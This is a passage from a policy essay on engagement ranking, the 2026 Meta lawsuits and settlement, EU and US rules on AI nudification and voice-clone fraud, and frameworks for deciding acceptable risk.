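The study measures differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers vary. Compared with the newest tweets, the tweets that engagement ranking chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24 SD). They made readers angrier but also slightly happier. Overall, users wanted to see these tweets slightly more than the newest ones (by 0.06 SD), but they wanted the political ones less (by 0.18 SD). So Zuckerberg's argument roughly holds for Twitter's feed as a whole but fails for political tweets.

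The researchers also built a feed for each user from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. These feeds were less angry and hostile, but almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents remained about as common. Giving people what they ask for could therefore make their feeds calmer but more one-sided.

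That study captured each feed at only one moment, so it can't show whether the tweets had a lasting effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed people's feeds for a week during the 2024 US election campaign. They gave 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) a browser extension that could rearrange the feed as it loaded. They used a language model to identify political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes. One experiment moved these posts far down some people's feeds, and another added more of them. Control groups installed the extension but kept their ordinary feeds.

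People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American attitudes, but that trend is less than a degree a year. The margins of error are wide, running from almost no effect to about twice the measured one. While people were scrolling, the changes in their feeds raised or lowered their anger and sadness by about four to five points out of 100, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions after the experiment ended.

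Neither experiment significantly changed how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted things. This suggests X could reduce the harm cheaply. But the experiments were too small to detect a drop of about 1%, which a large advertising company would care about.

In earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, switching people to a chronological feed had no measurable effect on polarisation. A likely reason for the different results is that a chronological feed changes almost everything a person sees, while Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts most likely to cause hostility.

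### What happens when people leave

In the largest experiments, people stopped using the apps. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues compared people who gave up Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who gave it up for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. The Facebook improvement would move someone at the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

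The Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35, and the Instagram effect from women under 25. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so the pattern could be due to chance. A companion paper, *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), found that leaving the apps had little or no effect on people's political views or their dislike of opposing parties.

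People who leave an app know that they have left, so their expectations might affect how they say they feel. Meta made a similar objection in November 2025 to a deactivation study of its own. In *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, Meta argues that the study showed only that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them "thought they felt better" without it. Expectations are less of a problem for the experiments on X, where 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

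Leaving an app removes messages and friends' posts as well as recommendations. These results could therefore understate the harm from the feed if chatting with friends makes people happier, or overstate it if chatting makes them miserable.

All of these experiments studied adults, and most of the newer research on teenagers is observational. Meta's list of helpful research includes two such studies from 2026. *Social Media Use and Well-Being Across Adolescent Development*, which covered about 100,000 Australian schoolchildren, found that wellbeing tended to be best among moderate users and worse among non-users and the heaviest users. The other, published in the *Journal of Public Health*, followed about 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester for three school years and found no evidence that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression later.

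These studies count against the claim that social media harms the typical teenager. But nobody randomly assigned these teenagers to use it more or less, so other differences between heavy and light users could hide an effect or create a false one. Hours of use also don't show what was in the feed, so the data would not distinguish a girl who spends two hours a day on Instagram seeing mostly posts about dogs from one who spends the same time seeing mostly posts about dieting.

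### Small averages and severe cases

An average improvement of 0.04 SD could mean that everyone felt very slightly better without Instagram, or that 2% of people improved by 2 SD, a huge change, and the other 98% felt no different. In the second case, the app would be seriously harming 200,000 of every ten million users. An average can't distinguish these cases, just as prevalence can't show whether a few users see most of the abuse. If the app also makes some people happier, the harm to others must be larger to produce the same average.

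Meta's best statistical argument is that teenage depression has fallen while social media use has stayed level or risen. Meta cites a US government survey in which the share of 12-to-17-year-olds who had a major depressive episode in the past year fell from 20.8% in 2021 to 15.4% in 2024. The share who had serious suicidal thoughts fell from nearly 13% to 10%, and the share who attempted suicide fell from 3.6% to 2.7%.

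This is reasonable evidence against the idea that more social media must mean more depression, but much weaker evidence that the apps don't harm anyone. Suppose social media accounted for two percentage points of the depression rate in both years. Depression from all other causes would then have fallen from 18.8% to 13.4%, and the published totals would be the same. The comparison also starts in 2021, a pandemic year when teenagers had many other reasons to be depressed. Campaigners who blame social media for the rise in teenage depression during the 2010s face the same difficulty, since other things changed in those years too.

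Courts can avoid some of this uncertainty because their cases don't always depend on the average effect on all teenagers. A jury in an injury case has to decide whether a product harmed one person, and a state that accuses a company of deception has to show that the company's statements were misleading.

### What the courts decided in 2026

Three American cases ended the quiet phase, although ranking was never the sole issue in any of them.

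| Case | Main allegations | Amount | Role of recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, March | Negligent, addictive design | $6 million from Meta and Google | Part of a package with infinite scroll and autoplay |
| New Mexico, March and August | Misleading the public and failing to protect children from predators | $375 million, then $567 million, from Meta | Minor |
| 47 states, August | Misleading the public, features that cause compulsive use, and collecting young children's data | Up to $17.1 billion from Meta | Part of the claim about compulsive use |

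The plaintiff in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. She testified that she withdrew from her friends and family, developed depression and body dysmorphia, and ran to the school bathroom to check her likes. Her lawyers compared the apps to a "digital casino", citing infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. On 25 March, the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%.

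The jury only had to find that Kaley's compulsive use of the apps was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not that the apps caused all of them. Meta and Google pointed to records of abuse at home and noted that her therapist had never documented social media as a factor. Meta also argued that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Google said the case was based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it described as a streaming platform. Both companies promised to appeal, and Meta had done so by 10 July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

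Kaley's lawyers focused on design to get around Section 230. That makes it hard to isolate the role of ranking. An endless feed is addictive only if the next post is worth seeing, and ranking finds that post. But a plaintiff who complains that the system chose the wrong posts comes close to complaining about the posts' content, which Section 230 may protect. Infinite scroll and autoplay are easier to challenge because they work the same way whatever the posts contain.

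An award of $6 million is tiny for companies of this size, but the case was a test for about 2,000 others. If every plaintiff won the same amount, the total would be $12 billion, though many of those cases are presumably weaker and some could be stronger. In April, Massachusetts' highest court made design claims easier to bring by ruling that Section 230 doesn't automatically block them, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026).

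On 24 March, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million civil penalty on Meta for misleading consumers about the safety of Facebook and Instagram, especially the danger from child predators. The state then asked Judge Bryan Biedscheid to order fundamental changes, including limits on addictive features. In August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treating young people, according to Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

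Most of the changes he ordered involve information screens about safety tools, better detection of users under 13, and a way for schools to report those users. None of the changes would alter how Meta ranks posts. He thought it would be unfair to make Meta verify children's ages when its competitors didn't have to. The two amounts together equal less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit. The company said it would appeal.

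The states brought the largest case. It accused Meta of making deceptive statements about risk, deploying features that "induce compulsive use", and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. Only the second accusation directly concerns recommendation. The trial began in Oakland on 18 August, and Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

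Only about $12 billion of Meta's settlement with the states is guaranteed. The other $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar restrictions and together paying the same amount, as Ortutay and Chan explain in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). News From The States reports that $459.3 million of the settlement resolves claims over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that improperly obtained Facebook users' data, rather than claims of harm to young people.

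### Does the settlement change ranking?

The settlement does not require Meta to change its ranking weights, and engagement ranking remains the default. Meta must let teenagers switch from personalised ranking to a chronological feed of posts from friends and accounts they follow, and let them turn off autoplay. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* notes that Meta only has to remind them about the chronological feed four times a year.

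Very few teenagers are likely to switch to the chronological feed. At the Oakland trial, a former Instagram data scientist testified that only 0.165% of teenagers had turned on an optional prompt to take a break, according to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*. When he raised this, his manager told him not to worry because the team existed partly to protect Meta from lawsuits. Even if 2% switched, the other 98% would still see posts ranked by engagement.

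EU law requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says this hasn't measurably improved young people's satisfaction or wellbeing. That could be because few people use the option or because a chronological feed isn't much better. Twitter's users slightly preferred engagement ranking overall, so making everyone's feed chronological might not be popular. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) suggests keeping personalisation but basing it on preferences users state themselves, unless an adult chooses otherwise. That would be closer to giving the survey answers in the dieting example much more weight.

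The privacy group Center for Digital Democracy argues in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that the settlement affects Meta's features but not the underlying engine. The settlement also leaves infinite scroll in place, as a Stanford researcher told Bansal and Hendrix in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026).

But the settlement could reduce harm a good deal by limiting how much of the feed teenagers see. By default, they will get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and no access to the feed between midnight and 6 a.m. A teenager who now spends four hours a day on the apps would see about half as many recommended posts, while one who spends an hour would see no fewer. If the heaviest users suffer the most severe harm, the limit would affect the teenagers most at risk without anyone having to identify them.

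It also has gaps. Parents can raise the limit, videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards it, and teenagers can move to TikTok when their time runs out. The limit expires after five years unless Meta's rivals accept similar rules, in which case it falls to one hour and lasts ten years.

These limits also burden other people. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that Meta will have to estimate every user's age, including adults', and treat new users who refuse as teenagers. The settlement caps how often the age checks may mistake a minor for an adult. For commercially available methods, the caps after a year are 3% for ages 13 to 15 and 10% for ages 16 and 17. The settlement doesn't cap how often the checks may mistake an adult for a minor, which encourages Meta to misclassify too many adults, although they can appeal. EFF also fears that pressure from the states will lead Meta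 to hide information about sexual health from teenagers.

The money does even less to change ranking. Spread over ten years, the guaranteed $12 billion comes to $1.2 billion a year, about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The payments also don't change if the feed becomes more or less harmful. They resemble a bill for past harm, unlike Taiwan's fines for each scam ad. Some people at Meta had thought of fines as a bill to be paid. The day before the settlement, the states showed the jury a 2023 slide about regulation that read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine", according to the Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026). The Instagram design director who had co-authored the presentation said he didn't remember writing it.

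Still, the settlement forces Meta to make changes it had avoided because of their cost. Platformer reports evidence that Meta estimated hiding like counts would reduce its advertising revenue by 1%, and then declined to hide them by default. It will now have to do so on teenagers' own posts. Thousands of lawsuits from families and school districts remain, which may also push Meta to change its ranking voluntarily.

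A law that directly restricted ranking would face a constitutional challenge. In November 2025, Meta sued over California's limits on personalised feeds for minors. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), Meta says its employees use algorithms to "curate" other people's posts, and it relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treats such curation as expression. This argument is strongest when the ranking reflects an editorial judgement, such as demoting graphic violence, and weaker when the software simply shows people whatever they are most likely to watch. The Court expressly left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Calvert notes that critics think some of the settlement's terms would be unconstitutional if a statute imposed them. Meta could agree to those terms voluntarily, and it could have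 voluntarily agreed to change its ranking too.

Compulsive use of Facebook and Instagram by American teenagers no longer meets the test for quiet acceptance, because elected officials and a judge have openly approved a two-hour limit. The harm to adults from engagement ranking still meets it. Platforms can measure the effects of ranking with experiments like the one on X and could reduce some of them. No accountable American body has chosen the present level of harm, and each user's share is usually too small to sue over.

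### Europe's action on addictive design

The European Union has challenged ranking more directly. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its personalised recommender system, infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, breaks the Digital Services Act. The Commission considered that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, including children, and that its screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the findings and can contest them before any final decision.

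The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, including those from recommender systems, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove that TikTok made a particular child ill. This avoids both the dispute about what caused Kaley's depression and the American problem of separating design from content. The Act also covers adults, whom the American settlement mostly leaves out.

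The Commission suggested that TikTok gradually disable infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. The first two changes are fairly easy to check, but "adapting" the recommender system could mean anything from giving survey answers slightly more weight to ignoring watch time. In the dieting example, TikTok could raise the weight on survey answers from zero to 3 and tell the Commission it had adapted its system, but the girl would still see the video first.

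## Why are some AI harms banned while others become routine?

The European Commission has suggested that TikTok "adapt" its recommender system. By contrast, since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned companies from offering AI tools for undressing people in photos without their consent. In 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish such images, and since May 2026 platforms there have had to remove them on request. Voice-clone fraud and AI-generated spam have mostly led to warnings and advice, such as agreeing on a family code word.

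The best explanation is that "nudification" apps have almost no legitimate use, while speech synthesis and chatbots have many. This explains why no legislature has banned voice cloning, but not why companies can still sell voice clones to anyone who ticks a box.

### What the two laws prohibit

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers real intimate images and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. The Act makes it a crime to publish a forgery of an adult without consent if the publisher intends or causes harm, with exceptions for matters of public concern and for anything the person depicted chose to expose in public. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is under 18. The Act also criminalises threatening to publish a forgery, but not making one and keeping it private.

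Platforms must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know about. The FTC began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026 and can seek up to $53,088 per violation. It soon warned 12 companies with nudification tools that they seemed to offer victims no way to request removal.

A platform that removes an image in good faith isn't liable even if the image turns out to be lawful. The Act therefore makes wrongly leaving an image up far more expensive for the platform than wrongly removing one. Suppose a wrongful removal costs the platform $10 because it annoys users, and ignoring a valid request costs the full $53,088. By the threshold rule, the platform should remove anything that is more than about 0.02% likely to break the law. If the FTC penalised only one missed request in a thousand, the expected cost of ignoring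 a valid request would be about $53 and the threshold would rise to 16%. That is still far below the 95% certainty that Meta requires before it bans an advertiser.

The drawback is that platforms have little reason to check whether a removal request is honest. The Act sets no penalty for false requests, and its exception for matters of public concern applies to the crime but not to the duty to remove content.

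The EU ban, an amendment to its AI Act, targets the tools. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough", according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of the person in sexually explicit activities. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Companies can still sell a general image generator if it has adequate technical safeguards, according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

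The EU's ban on AI nudifiers had little visible effect on its first day. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The journalists tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photo. None rejected it, and six produced a nude image for free. Because the picture showed nobody real, the test can't prove that the sites would undress a real person without consent. Regulators will face the same difficulty unless they can inspect the software or use volunteers' photos.

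*EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that one day into the ban, only one site seemed to have gone, and it had operated under Estonian law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament (MEP) who has herself been a target of deepfakes, compared the unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too short to judge a law, especially when many of the companies may be outside the EU.

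### How common is the abuse?

The largest known burst of sexualised AI images came from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, after it gained a picture-editing feature in late December 2025. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also counted images of men and children, estimated a total of about 3 million in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. X restricted the feature on 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

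Those totals overstate how many images the new laws would cover. "Sexualised" is broader than "intimate", and people often used Grok to make images of others in bathing suits, which neither law clearly prohibits.

Surveys of victims avoid this problem. In a study across 11 countries by UNICEF, the child protection network ECPAT and Interpol, at least 1.2 million children said that someone had turned their pictures into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some countries this was one child in 25, according to UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026).

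Use of the dedicated sites seems to be growing. The ten that Mantzarlis examined had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU. A year earlier, ten leading sites had just over 10 million, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. The two lists may contain different sites, and a visit doesn't always produce an image, so use could have grown much less than fourfold. But there is no sign that the American law, which took full effect between the two counts, has reduced demand.

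### Fraud was already illegal

Existing law explains part of the contrast. Lawmakers didn't need to ban voice-clone fraud because tricking people out of their money has long been a crime, but sexual deepfakes of adults fell into a legal gap. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who led work on the ban, told Euronews that there seemed to be a "lacuna in the law".

The EU could also add its ban to an existing bill, which the European Commission had proposed in November 2025, mainly to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its rules. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes how the Grok scandal followed within weeks and became a test of existing EU law. Parliament passed the amended bill by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, but the vote covered the whole package, so it doesn't show how many MEPs supported the ban itself.

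The more telling difference is in companies' legal duties. An American platform has 48 hours to act on a valid report of a nude deepfake but no such deadline for a report of a scammer. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company acted on very few valid reports of scammers.

A removal duty suits images better than phone calls because an image keeps doing harm while it stays up. By the time Del Mastro knew the call was fake, there was nothing to take down and the money had probably gone. The equivalent duty for fraud would be to delay suspicious payments or refund the victim, as British banks must. A removal deadline would work for scam ads, though. In September 2026, the FTC asked for comments on changing its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies so that it addresses ad systems that help scammers, according to Newsroom America. That rule wouldn't cover a scammer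 who imitates somebody's daughter.

### Five explanations

Researchers were studying why societies act on some dangers and live with others long before deepfakes existed. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, voluntary or controllable they were. Two factors explained most of the variation in these ratings. Hazards high on "dread" seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair, while "unknown" hazards are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated, almost regardless of how many people it killed. American students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

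The economist Thomas Schelling drew a different distinction, between identified and statistical victims, in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968). People will send money for an operation to prolong one six-year-old girl's life, but few will react to news that a hospital's budget is too small and slightly more patients will die. Experiments have found a weaker effect than this example suggests. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley found an average correlation of only about 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help.

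William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat (1980) asked why so few injuries lead to legal disputes. They argued that an injured person must first recognise the injury ("naming"), then hold somebody responsible ("blaming"), and finally ask that person or company for a remedy ("claiming"). A dispute begins when the other side refuses. For example, shipyard workers who installed asbestos used to assume that trouble breathing came with the job. They could seek compensation only after they saw it as a disease that somebody had caused. Most injuries drop out at one of these steps, so a harm can be common and serious without reaching a court.

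In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how an organisation can get used to danger. In 1981, engineers found that hot gas had damaged a rubber seal in one of the space shuttle's booster rockets, damage the design did not allow for. They studied it and judged it an acceptable risk. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance".

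The last explanation is economic. Banning a product prevents harm but also stops honest use. A ban on nudification apps stops very few honest users, but a ban on voice cloning would stop many, including researchers who simulate voice disorders.

The table compares each explanation with what happened in four cases.

| Explanation | Sexual deepfakes | Voice-clone fraud | Spam | Harm to teenagers from feeds |
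|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | Specific bans | Mostly warnings | Mostly filtering | Verdicts and a settlement |
| Dread and unfamiliarity (Slovic) | Fits: new and hard to avoid | Fails: also new and frightening | Fits: familiar and merely annoying | Partly: parents dread it, but feeds are familiar |
| Identified victims (Schelling) | Fits: each image shows a particular person | Fails: victims have told their stories publicly | Fits: nobody knows who lost what | Partly: true of the Los Angeles case, less so of the states' case |
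| Naming, blaming and claiming (Felstiner and colleagues) | Partly: some victims never find the images | Fits: victims can't find the criminal | Fits: losses are too small to claim | Fits: lawyers blamed specific design features |
| Normalisation of deviance (Vaughan) | Fails: years of abuse still led to bans | Partly: fits platforms and banks better than victims | Fits: providers expect some to get through | Fails: courts didn't accept what companies had |
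| Little legitimate use | Fits, at least for dedicated apps | Fits: speech synthesis has many good uses | Partly: spam has few good uses, but chatbots have many | Partly: explains limits on use instead of a ban |

Four cases are too few to establish why some AI harms are banned and others become routine. Anyone who already knows the outcomes can make most of these explanations fit, so the cases where an explanation fails are more informative.

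Dread alone can't be enough to get a harm banned. A caller who says he has kidnapped someone's daughter, and plays what sounds like her voice, is about as frightening as consumer fraud gets. Slovic's studies measured what people wanted governments to do, and most adults in Gallup's survey wanted the government to do more about scams. But Congress hasn't given phone carriers or payment companies a duty like the one it gave platforms for intimate images.

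It is also not enough for victims to have names and faces, since Del Mastro told her story to a Senate committee. A narrower version of Schelling's idea, that lawmakers act faster when the identified victims are people like themselves, may explain more. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and linked 50 of them, including about one in six of the women, to deepfake pornography. But only eight MEPs, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Many of the others had only a page linking their biography to a nudification tool, or a search result with no image behind it. The study came out after Parliament had passed the ban, so it couldn't have influenced the vote, although some MEPs may have known about the problem from experience.

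Felstiner and colleagues' account explains lawsuits better than statutes. It fits Kaley's case in Los Angeles because her lawyers had to describe her injury as compulsive use and blame features such as infinite scroll before they could claim anything. It also fits the British fraud victims who never asked for a refund, many of whom blamed themselves. But the EU ban protects even people who never found out that someone made a picture of them. Britain's refund rule also shows that a regulator can create a right to claim before many victims have demanded one.

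Vaughan's theory explains how a harm becomes routine but not why anyone would ban it. Sexual deepfakes were well on the way to becoming routine. Indicator found more than 25,000 ads for nudification tools on Meta's platforms in 2025. The Grok scandal may have interrupted that process in Europe, as the Challenger disaster did at NASA, but it can't explain the American law, which was already seven months old.

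Vaughan's theory also fits Meta imperfectly. The engineers she studied believed the shuttle was safe to fly, whereas Meta's managers knew that many of the ads were scams and weighed the cost of stopping them. That looks more like calculation than gradual self-deception, although a team that has ignored 96% of valid reports for long enough may come to see ignoring only 75% as an ambitious target.

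The economic explanation fits best, but it depends on how lawmakers define the product. A site that advertises undressing people is an easy case, but a general image editor that can produce nudes is much harder because it also has many legitimate uses. In July 2026, Grok's maker, xAI, sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Masnick, writing on the technology site Techdirt, condemned the apps but argued that the law was so broad and badly drafted that it was clearly unconstitutional.

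Banning the apps also leaves the underlying models available, so anyone can build a new app on the same model after a regulator closes the old one. The research group AI Forensics audited image tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and found that only 3% moderated their output, according to The Next Web.

The economic explanation fails for voice cloning. The technology has too many good uses to ban, but the EU's treatment of image generators shows that a ban isn't the only option. A similar rule for voices would let companies keep selling clones if they took adequate steps to prevent abuse. Descript's spoken consent statement would be one such step, and it would barely inconvenience honest customers. Many nudification sites rely on a tick-box to establish consent, as did most of the voice-cloning products that Consumer Reports tested. In the EU, a nudification site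 now risks a €35 million fine if a tick-box isn't an adequate safeguard, but the ban doesn't cover voice clones, even one that imitates someone's daughter crying for help.

This difference has a reasonable defence, since reported losses to family-emergency calls are small and criminals could switch to free software. But people who make sexual deepfakes could also switch, and the EU still decided that making that abuse less convenient was worthwhile.

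### How counting can hide a routine harm

Lawmakers are less likely to act on a harm that seems to be declining, and incident databases, a common way of counting AI harms, make routine harms seem to decline. These databases collect news reports of harm involving AI. They are useful for identifying new kinds of harm, because a newspaper will cover the first fake kidnapping call that uses a cloned voice, but it has much less reason to cover the thousandth. If criminals make 1,000 such calls one year and the press reports one in ten, the database gains 100 entries. If they make 10,000 calls a few years later and the press reports one in 200, it gains only 50. Someone reading the annual totals would think the problem had halved, when the number of calls had grown tenfold.

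Incident entries also vary in how much they cover. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. Its entry *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* records billions of ads as one incident. The Grok episode has at least two entries with the same date, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) and *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). In the AI Incident Database, the Del Mastros' loss of $5,400 has its own entry. A count of such entries reflects how journalists divided the news into stories more than how much harm occurred.

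The summaries can also make a number seem firmer than it is. One of the Grok entries describes about 3 million "non-consensual" images, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate had estimated how many images were sexualised, not how many were made without the consent of the people in them.

Official statistics don't depend on news coverage, but an agency can't count a harm until it creates a category for it. The FBI didn't create one for AI-related complaints until 2025, after voice cloning had become cheap and easy. A new law doesn't necessarily make a harm easier to track. The Take It Down Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many removal requests they receive or how many they meet within the 48-hour deadline, so the public may not learn whether the rule works.

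Audits can fill some of the gap. Shultz and colleagues searched a fixed list of names on a fixed list of sites, without relying on reports from victims or journalists. Anyone who repeats the search next year can see whether the numbers have changed. A similar audit of scam ads would be harder for outsiders because each user sees different ads.

### Do people get used to it?

There is very little direct evidence on whether people get used to scams and synthetic media. Testing this would require asking the same people, or at least similar groups, the same questions over several years as their exposure grew. Gallup's survey covers only one year, so it shows that most Americans still object to scams, but not whether they objected more strongly in 2020.

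Behaviour is also hard to interpret. Most victims in that survey didn't report the scam to federal authorities. They may have stopped caring, or they may have cared a great deal but expected a report to achieve nothing. The remedy depends on the reason, since people who have given up on the authorities might start reporting again if reports led to refunds.

The closest experimental evidence concerns corporate wrongdoing. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) sent 607 American adults text messages with headlines about companies' misdeeds, such as a cosmetics firm harming animals, and repeated some of the headlines over 15 days. Participants then rated the misdeeds in the repeated headlines as less unethical than new ones. They also felt less angry about them, which seems to partly explain their milder judgments. If people respond to fraud the same way, constant warnings about cloned voices could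 make them both more careful and less outraged.

That is far from certain, because the experiment repeated identical headlines for two weeks, while people encounter different scams over many years and sometimes lose money to them. Familiarity could also make people stricter. Masnick argues that norms take time to form and that public disapproval of nudification is "still catching up to the technology". On that view, people may have tolerated some of these harms mainly because they hadn't yet decided what to think of them.

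## Who should decide the acceptable rate, and by what test?

People may live with a harm for years without deciding what they think of it, so its persistence is weak evidence that they accept it. Somebody still has to decide how much of it to allow, because checks that stop criminals also burden honest people. Companies now make most of these decisions in private. It would be better if a public body set and measured the tolerable rate and companies chose how to meet it. Britain regulates dangerous work in roughly this way, and the European Union does something similar for payment fraud.

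### Reading acceptance from behaviour

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use the risks Americans already lived with to estimate how much risk is acceptable. His method assumed that accident records reveal lasting social preferences. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) lists his three main findings. People seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. They seemed to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease. The risk they accepted rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they might accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

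Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to Starr's data and got very different results. In their fit, doubling the benefit multiplied the accepted risk by about 3.5 for voluntary risks and by more than 60 for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them arbitrarily because he had no estimate of its benefit. He had also valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, while industry output figures suggested no more than $100. Starr had qualified his findings, but others often cited them as if they were laws of behaviour.

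In 1978, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and some of their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally considered the existing risks too high. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in *What makes risk acceptable* (2016) with 83 Americans recruited online. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one where more safety would not be worth its cost. Judging by average answers, the group that had first rated each activity's risks wanted 20 of the 30 to be safer, and the group that had first rated the benefits wanted 24 to be safer.

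These answers are strong evidence against treating every existing risk as accepted, but they are a poor guide to the right level of risk. The group that rated risks wanted skiing made 12 times safer and smoking left about as it was, even though they considered smoking nearly twice as risky. Participants also didn't have to pay for the safety they asked for. *Risk within reason* warns that people are likely to demand extravagant precautions when they don't share the cost. Gallup's finding that most Americans want the government to do more about scams has the same problem.

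Behaviour is better evidence of consent when people can see a risk, refuse it and bargain over it. Coal miners come fairly close to meeting these conditions, since the danger is obvious and they can ask for higher pay or look for other work. Even so, Otway and Cohen found that smaller American coal mines generally paid less than larger ones, despite having more accidents. Facebook's users are in a much weaker position, because they couldn't see Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers until somebody leaked it, and they can't negotiate a lower one.

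Users can leave Facebook, but staying shows only that they prefer the whole service to nothing. If Facebook is worth $100 a year to a user and scam ads cost that user $20 a year on average, staying makes sense. It would still make sense even if Facebook could cut the $20 loss to $5 by spending $1. The user's decision to stay therefore can't show whether the present number of scams is acceptable.

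### Britain's limits on deadly risks

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, writes its limits down. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE divides risks into three regions according to a person's chance of dying from them in a year:

| Region | Workers | Members of the public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in exceptional cases |
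| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonable improvement is available |

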